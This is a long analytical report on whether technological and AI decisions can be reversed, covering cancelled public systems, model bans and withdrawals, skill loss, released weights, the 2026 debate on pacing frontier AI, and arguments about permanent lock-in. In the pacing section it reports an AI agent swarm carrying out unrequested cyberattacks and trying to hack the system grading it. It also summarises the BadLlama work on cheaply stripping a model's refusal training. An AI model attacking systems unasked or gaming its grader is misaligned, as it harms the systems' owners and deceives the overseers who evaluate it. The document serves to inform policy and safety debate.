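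The hardest technology to restrain would be one that gives its owner a large advantage over rivals, has no substitute and is easy to hide. None of the eight cases in the table clearly shows lasting restraint under all three conditions. Biological weapons, at least as Soviet leaders saw them, come closest to meeting those conditions, and restraint failed there for two decades. Eight cases chosen because they are well known can't prove that such restraint is impossible, but they suggest it would need much better inspection than the Biological Weapons Convention provided.

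### Ending use, repairing damage and losing knowledge

People can stop using a technology long before its effects disappear. As the United States phased out leaded petrol, the average American's blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. But the phase-out could not undo earlier poisoning, and the lead is still in the soil beside old roads.

The ozone layer is healing slowly. A molecule of CFC-12, once a common coolant, stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average. If nobody released any more, about 37% of today's CFC-12 would still be there after one century and 14% after two. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, about 80 years after governments signed the treaty. Germline editing could have even longer effects, because the three edited children may pass the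 changes on to their descendants.

Knowledge is usually the hardest thing to undo, though people do lose some of it. In the 2000s American engineers needed more of a secret warhead material known as Fogbank and found that they no longer knew how to make it. Their predecessors had kept few records, and most had retired. Working out the process again took years and tens of millions of dollars. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb design depends so much on hands-on skill that, if nobody practised it for long enough, people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The Fogbank case partly supports their argument, but the engineers eventually succeeded, and they knew from the start that the material could be made.

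With mirror life, people still have a chance to prevent the knowledge from being developed as well as used. According to WHO, some scientists want to stop at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could not reproduce by itself and might be useful for making medicines, so banning it could mean losing that benefit. But it could also be a major step towards a living mirror cell, and nobody could take back the instructions once they were published.

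## What has and has not been reversed in AI so far

How hard it is to undo a decision about AI depends largely on how many people would have to act. One agency can switch off a program that runs on its own computers. Retraining a whole profession would take years, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied.

### Cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or abandoned, including systems for detecting benefit fraud and assessing risks to children. The most common reason was that officials doubted the system worked. Protests, critical journalism and lawsuits also ended many of them, and several of these pressures often combined. The researchers looked only for cancellations, so their list can't show what share of such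 systems governments give up.

Companies have also reversed decisions about AI. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered calls. The staff's union said calls were rising, and within about a month the bank apologised and offered the workers their jobs back. The reversal was easy because the staff still knew the work. A bank that had relied on the system for ten years would have had to recruit and train a new department.

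As with leaded petrol, stopping a system doesn't repair the harm it has done. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but barely counts as AI, spread each welfare recipient's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half so appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, and received a demand for money they didn't owe. The government dropped the method in 2019, refunded hundreds of millions of dollars and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. But families told a royal commission that the demands had contributed to relatives' suicides.

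Some cancellations don't last. Virginia effectively banned its local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. When McDonald's ended a trial of AI ordering at more than 100 drive-through restaurants in 2024, it said it still expected to use voice ordering in future.

### Bans and withdrawn products

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after explaining more about how it used data, letting people object to that use, and adding an age check.

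Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass internet blocks. Some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, but others probably evaded the ban, so the recovery alone does not show that people could still do without it.

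In June 2026 the American government also banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The White House relied on export control law because the country had no safety law written for AI. Anthropic had to disable models it had already released (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

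Customers can also reverse a withdrawal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and protested. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. The protests delayed the withdrawal by six months, but users couldn't keep the model themselves because it ran only on computers that OpenAI controlled.

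### Skills

People who rely on AI may find it harder to go back to working without it because they have lost practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to spot them. They compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they did without AI in the three months after.

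| Colonoscopies done without AI | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

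But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, because another 734 patients in the study had AI-assisted colonoscopies in those three months, for a total of 1,382. Each doctor averaged only 34 unassisted procedures in the later period, which is too few to show reliably whose performance fell.

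Even if the doctors did lose skill, the study can't show whether the loss was permanent. To find out, researchers would have to test the doctors again after several months of practice without AI. Experienced doctors would probably recover at least some of the skill.

People who never learned the skill may be harder to help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed to give hints, or no chatbot. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with no chatbot, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. The chatbot that gave hints largely avoided this harm, so schools may be able to prevent it without giving up the technology. Recovery takes much longer when the people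 who could have taught the skill have retired, as the engineers who tried to remake Fogbank discovered.

### Chips and research methods

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), computer scientist Sara Hooker describes how whole lines of research can get stuck. A research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Researchers had developed many of the important ideas behind neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks needed vast numbers of simple calculations done at the same time, and ordinary processors did them one after another. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to do this work well. Hooker notes that in 2012 researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

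An abandoned idea in AI can come back. Neural networks were unfashionable for decades until a chip built for another industry made them the dominant method. That reversal depended on an invention that AI researchers had not planned. Hooker warned that such reversals were getting harder, because companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, and ideas that don't suit those chips look slow and expensive.

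Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, looked for signs of this in the subjects of AI papers. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Papers with authors from private companies had more influence than purely academic ones but covered a narrower range of topics, concentrating on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. This fits Arthur's model, in which a leading technology keeps attracting effort because it is ahead. It doesn't prove that anyone overlooked a better method, since researchers might have concentrated on neural networks because they worked. The enormous progress since 2020 supports that explanation.

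For years, AI companies depended on Nvidia's chips and on CUDA, the software used to program them. Part of this dependence has begun to weaken. In December 2026, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that the Chinese company DeepSeek was already serving substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek also published its inference code for the chips, making it easier for other companies to switch.

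Even this change of supplier took heavy outside pressure from American export controls, which had kept China from buying Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek's announcement was also about running a finished model, which is easier to move to different chips than training a new one. Huawei designed its chips for the same kind of neural network, so a researcher whose idea suits neither company's chips is no better off, and the research direction that Hooker and Klinger's team worried about remains in place.

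### Data centres

At the beginning of 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year and Google's owner, Alphabet, between $175 billion and $185 billion, much of it in data centres for AI. Companies that have spent so much will be reluctant to stop, but the lock-in may be short for such large investments, because chips wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build: 60 for chips that last five years and 40 for a building that lasts 20. Over those lifetimes, the chips cost 12 a year and the building 2. Electricity and staff cost another 5, so the owner needs to earn 19 a year to justify the project. If it earns only 12, the owner will regret building it but keep it running, because operating it costs only 5. After five years, replacing the chips and running the data centre would cost 17 a year, more than the 12 it earns, so the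 owner should close it or find another use for the building. In this example, the owner is stuck with a bad investment for about five years.

Communities can prevent construction more easily than they can reverse it. In January 2026, New Orleans and Madison, Wisconsin, each adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and other American cities and counties have taken similar steps. Residents object mostly to the noise and the demand for electricity and water. A moratorium preserves option value for the town by giving officials time to write rules, but it does little to slow AI as a whole if the company can build in the next county. Moratoriums also end. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began again in 2022, with stricter conditions on energy use.

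### Released weights

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and needs to work. Other companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run or alter the model. The developer can take down its own copy but cannot delete everyone else's.

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody posted them on a public forum, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another instead of from a central website. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies continued to circulate.

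A developer also can't enforce safeguards on a copy it doesn't control. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) took a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and removed most of that training for less than $200 while preserving the model's general abilities. A developer can fix a dangerous flaw for every user at once if the model runs on its own servers. If the weights are published, it can release a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it.

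Access to computing power still limits what people can do with a copy of an AI model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's H200, can hold slightly less than a seventh of that, so one copy needs eight chips. A criminal could rent eight chips for a few hours fairly cheaply. Running a thousand copies at once would take 8,000 chips, and a company that rents out chips on that scale might notice who was using them and why.

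The limit that computing power places on large-scale use of a released model weakens with time, because chips improve and developers get the same performance from smaller models. Governments can therefore restrict large-scale use for some years after a release by controlling computing power, and perhaps gain time to prepare defences, but they cannot take the model back this way. A stolen model can be as irretrievable as a published one, which is why companies care so much about guarding unreleased weights.

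### The call to slow down

The pace of AI development is harder to classify, because people can change it without undoing anything. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described development of the most advanced models as "sort of paused", though nobody had formally agreed to slow down. A month earlier, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the American government to build the means to pace development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

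On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei's first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

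Amodei thought the pause that others had proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
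2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and letting evaluators confirm it, and he said explicitly that he did not mean a halt to training.

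His rivals responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven that evening, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman had also decided that OpenAI would not go public that year because the company had too much safety work to do.

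President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". On 14 September he called the warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. According to Garekar, Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. DuPont is a partial precedent, because it supported international limits on CFCs in 1986, although it expected to sell the substitutes.

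### The division within the industry

Not everyone in the industry wanted a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Huang dismissed the risks as overblown and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed the plan. David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer ones. He also told companies frightened by their unreleased models to slow down on their own and stop pretending they needed permission.

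Sacks was right that no law required the companies to continue, but in a prisoner's dilemma no company wants to slow down alone. Some agreements among competitors might break antitrust law, so Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver. Altman thought companies could begin safety work without one.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies can profit from. He wanted the public, not the industry, to have that power, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leader does have an interest in keeping everyone in their present positions, but that does less to explain why Altman and Musk also supported the slowdown, since their companies were behind Anthropic by Karpf's account.

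China's government was no more receptive than Trump. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Amodei had asked for limits on AI while urging the United States not to sell China advanced chips, and some observers in China saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve America's lead.

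According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei had expected these difficulties and ranked possible agreements by how hard they would be to reach. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

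### From the White House accord to the six-week delay

On 29 September, Trump brought the companies together to sign a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. They accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal obligations (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?*). Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, and Amodei called the accord "a start". The same day, OpenAI announced products that could act for longer and more independently.

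After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline between China and the United States for reporting AI incidents. It might help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Amodei (2026) proposed a law to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The law would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

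Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to guard the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

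These waits would have very different effects. Suppose a company needs 90 days of work with its newest model to build the next one, and makes no progress during the wait.

| Wait before using a new model | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 104 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 150 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 180 | 2.0 |

The 14-day wait slows progress by about a seventh, and the 90-day wait halves it. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

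OpenAI published its own proposal that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but insisted that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. They wanted AI labs to agree on such limits and to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this amounted to no limits at all. His suspicion is reasonable as long as the limits can "evolve" and nobody outside the companies decides when they do.

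### How much of a slowdown this was

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. Nine months later, it delayed its next model without waiting for other developers to do the same.

The two decisions are consistent, because Anthropic can choose to wait without having promised to. But rivals and governments can plan around a promise and complain if the company breaks it. They can rely much less on a delay that Anthropic can end whenever it likes.

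Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Embedded evaluators could check this if they had access to the company's earlier plans. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, which is the first of Amodei's three steps and the one that companies have started to take.

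Another commenter used a hypothetical example to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, competing rather than dropping out raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%.

This calculation assumes that the rival behaves the same way whether or not Anthropic competes. If losing its closest competitor let the rival slow down, and this raised the rival's chance of success above 70%, Anthropic would do better to drop out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues similarly that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence makes others race too. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The result depends heavily on how strongly one company's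 speed affects another's, which nobody has measured.

By Amodei's figures, American companies can't provide the extra year or two he wants by themselves. He thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and that slowing by more than their lead would let Chinese projects overtake them. A six-week delay would use about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, but a year or two would use at least all of it, so his plan depends on an agreement with China or on export controls that lengthen the lead.

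### Whether anyone could have chosen otherwise

Four of the most powerful people in AI said on the same day that development should be slower, and most Americans polled that month agreed. The companies still had no agreement on how much to slow down, no common way to measure the pace and no penalty for any company that didn't slow down. Each now had less reason to fear that it was alone in wanting to slow down but, as in the race game, still needed grounds to trust that the others would act.

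The slowdown's failure doesn't show that slowing down was impossible, because Trump never tried to arrange it. He had the power to help, for example by supporting an antitrust waiver or asking Congress for binding rules, so his refusal is evidence only of what he preferred. His government had already shown in June that it could take two leading models out of use, with a law written for another purpose. If he had tried to arrange a slowdown and companies had evaded it, that would be evidence that governments can't control the pace.

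Competition with China put real pressure on the president to refuse, and a determinist could argue that any president would have done the same. Xi's government also dismissed the proposal. But the two governments agreed on a hotline within weeks, so they could cooperate on AI when they saw an advantage in it. Neither tested whether the other would accept a verified limit on self-improvement.

American politicians will soon have another chance to decide on new AI restrictions. Lotz reports that calls for them are growing and that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift after the midterm elections. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic plans to begin training its next model.

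## Arguments that some outcomes of AI would be permanent

If the new Congress rejects limits on AI in January, a later one could still adopt them. But some philosophers and AI researchers argue that more advanced AI could lead to outcomes that nobody could change later. If only extreme outcomes last, the doom-or-paradise view could be right about the distant future, even if AI first brings decades of mixed good and bad.

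### Why a middling future might not last

Bostrom makes the best case that only two extremes would last, in the same paper as his completion conjecture. He considers four long-run futures for humanity: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a levelling-off of technology not far above today's, and what he calls a posthuman condition, in which technology or wealth has radically changed human life, for example by letting people live for a thousand years. He thinks that repeated collapse and a levelling-off would probably both end, leaving only extinction and the posthuman condition.

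Suppose that in every century humanity has a 5% chance of dying out, a 10% chance of reaching a lasting posthuman condition and an 85% chance of staying in between. The chance of still being in between is about 20% after 1,000 years (0.85 to the tenth power) and about 3 in 10,000 after 5,000 years. Humanity almost certainly ends up at one extreme, and a posthuman condition is twice as likely as extinction. Someone can therefore expect humanity to stay in between this century and still think the long run has only two possible endings.

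Bostrom doubts that technology could stay near its present level for good. No known law of physics would keep it there, and people can overcome most technical difficulties step by step, given thousands of years. They could also decide to stop, but every country and underground group would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. Even Japan's limits on guns lasted only about two centuries. Endless collapse and recovery is no easier to explain, because something would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial considerations*, he compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad or travel through space for a long time, but it can't hover for long.

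Bostrom states that a permanent middle is unlikely only if the chance of leaving it does not shrink too quickly. If that chance starts at 15% and halves every century, humanity has about a 73% chance of staying in the middle forever. He says this could happen if, for example, a very stable political system used surveillance and control of the population to preserve the status quo.

### Permanent futures that are neither doom nor paradise

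Bostrom's two lasting states differ in how advanced civilisation is, not in how good it is. A cruel government with superb technology would be at the posthuman end of his scale, so the advanced state could be an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

A permanent outcome could also be mediocre. The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi consider this possibility in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They criticise Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which tells people who care about the long run to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. They argue that such a narrow focus makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, argues that values, institutions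 and the distribution of power could all be locked in during this century, and that people can influence which ones are.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example of how a mixed future could last. If a star system turns out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. Suppose tyrants got a fifth of the stars and decent governments got the rest. That outcome would be neither doom nor paradise, but it could last as long as either.

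Extinction is the clearest case of a permanent outcome, because nobody would be left to reverse it. MacAskill adds that intelligent life might still return. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually, and he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the probability that our part of the universe would stay empty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The possibility of successors doesn't reduce the harm to the people who would die, but it makes the long-run case against extinction depend partly on whether those successors would be worse than us.

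### How advanced AI could preserve a goal

Rulers have always had trouble controlling the distant future because they die, their heirs want different things, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do virtually any intellectual work as well as people, could remove these obstacles. MacAskill retells their argument using an imaginary government, company or alliance that is too powerful for anyone to challenge and wants its constitution to last forever.

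1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce it, for example through robot soldiers and police that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs in use learn and change, it restarts the original to check that they still have the same goals.

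MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Copying is the easiest step to defend. Suppose each of five sites has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in a given year is 1 in 10 billion, or about 1 in 10,000 over a million years. No dynasty could protect itself so easily against running out of heirs. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because one war or one software flaw could destroy or corrupt every copy at once.

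Training the AGI is much harder, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI a goal reliably. If the training goes wrong, the AGI may preserve some other goal just as faithfully. The fourth step wouldn't help, because the original would have the same fault. The AGI would also preserve its makers' mistakes about questions they never foresaw.

MacAskill describes several other ways for values to last. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the government and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design the next generation's preferences wouldn't need to spy on their citizens, because they would never want to rebel. People might also make some of their own beliefs unshakeable to prove their loyalty to a religion or party. And once people had invented everything there was to invent, no new technology would threaten those in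 power.

These arguments can hold even if people remain able to change the outcome. MacAskill prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" partly because powerful people might be able to change a society at any time but never choose to.

Rulers could also make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each step has a 90% chance of success, the leaders have about a 17% chance of completing the 17 steps needed to cover a million years. This depends on each period of control being longer than the last. If each step gained them only 10 more years, they would need 100,000 successes in a row, and their chance would be practically zero.

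MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't derive this figure from a model, so it is best read as his judgement. Even if he is right, about two-thirds of the variance would remain.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that this overlooks the possibility that smaller harms from AI, of the kind people usually call ethical or social risks, could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. She calls the first kind of risk decisive and the second accumulative.

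To see how damage could accumulate, suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage to its institutions each year, and six problems, such as fraud and disinformation, each do 2 units of damage a year. The total is 12, so 2 more units go unrepaired every year, even though the society could easily cope with any one of the problems alone. Solving one of the six would stop the decline. But if the damage eventually cut the society's capacity for repair from 10 units to 6, it would have to solve three.

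People would thus have many chances to prevent an accumulative catastrophe, but no obvious moment to act. Bostrom mentions the geographer Jared Diamond's term for this difficulty, "creeping normalcy", in which people accept a change that comes in small steps but would have resisted it if it had come all at once. In Kasirzadeh's account, present harms could lead to extinction, so her distinction also weakens the contrast between the two.

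In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of such a decline. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and the customer has wages to spend.

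If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Even cruel past governments needed people to work and fight for them, which limited how badly they could neglect their people. AI could remove that limit without anyone planning it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. Companies that insist on close human supervision would lose to companies that let AI make decisions faster. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to do without AI later. Doctors and students who lose practice may already be finding it harder to work without AI.

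They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps through government payments, but gradually lose influence over the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The milder one would be an unusual catastrophe, since living standards might never fall below today's.

Pensioners do little paid work but still have plenty of influence, because they vote and own property. This counterexample is only mildly reassuring, because their governments still depend on working people, most of whom expect to retire one day, and nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

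Kulveit and colleagues call the final loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because each remedy depends on another source of power. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, but only while governments still answer to voters and companies haven't used their wealth to change the rules. This explains why a late reversal would be hard, but it doesn't show that people would wait that long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both this scenario and Kasirzadeh's assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash or a ten-year ban might give people time to notice what they were losing.

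### Beliefs that come back as evidence

AI could also entrench beliefs that nobody set out to preserve. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that chatbots learn beliefs from people and repeat them to other people, who treat the answers as fresh evidence. Developers then train the next chatbots on what those people write. Under this hypothesis, everyone grows more confident in the beliefs without learning anything new.

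Their model has *N* agents, and two numbers, λ₁ and λ₂, measure how much people and AI trust each other. The critical point is

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the left-hand side at each of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false belief in every simulation. With 101 agents, raising both trust levels from 0.09 to 0.11 increases the left-hand side from 0.81 to 1.21, so a small increase in trust could lead the group to settle on a false belief.

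They also examined people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT models and found that the topics suddenly became less diverse after new versions came out, and stayed that way. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or be useful for different tasks, and less diverse conversations aren't necessarily less accurate.

Lock-in is permanent in this model only if people's trust in chatbots stays the same. People who caught a chatbot making a serious mistake would presumably trust it less, which could bring the group back below the critical point. For a false belief to last for centuries, something would have to prevent people from discovering that it was false, such as a government that controlled both the chatbots and the evidence.

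### How small the yearly risk would have to be

A regime is likely to last for a very long time only if its chance of ending in any given year is very small. If it has the same chance *h* of ending every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
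| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.00007% (7 in 10 million) | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

A regime with a 1% risk of ending each year would seem secure to anyone living under it, but it has only about 4 chances in 100,000 of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 million from all causes, including war, software faults and a ruler changing their mind.

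The most obvious objection to predictions of permanent rule is that no past regime has come close to it. MacAskill replies that the past may be a poor guide, comparing history to a roulette ball that moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions brought down past regimes, and advanced AI might remove all four threats. The comparison is reasonable, but it allows for many lasting outcomes besides doom and paradise.

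He also gives historical evidence that people will try. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The crusade also shows that a regime's effects can outlast it, since the Cathars didn't come back after popes lost most of their political power.

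Another reply is that the risk itself is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI makes a regime almost perfectly secure, and a 90% chance that the regime still has a 1% yearly risk. The regime then has about a 10% chance of lasting 1,000 years, because it would almost certainly survive if AI had made it secure. This is true even though the average risk in the first year is about 0.9%, which would seem to rule out such a long future. Dismissing permanent rule therefore requires being very confident that AI couldn't make a regime secure, and a high average risk doesn't justify that confidence.

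The same uncertainty makes it nearly impossible to verify that a regime is permanent. As a rule of thumb, if something has gone *n* years without failing, we can be 95% confident that its yearly risk of failure is below 3 ÷ *n*. For a country that has lasted 250 years without collapsing, that limit is 1.2%. Showing by experience alone that the yearly risk is below 7 in 10 million would take about 4.3 million years without a collapse.

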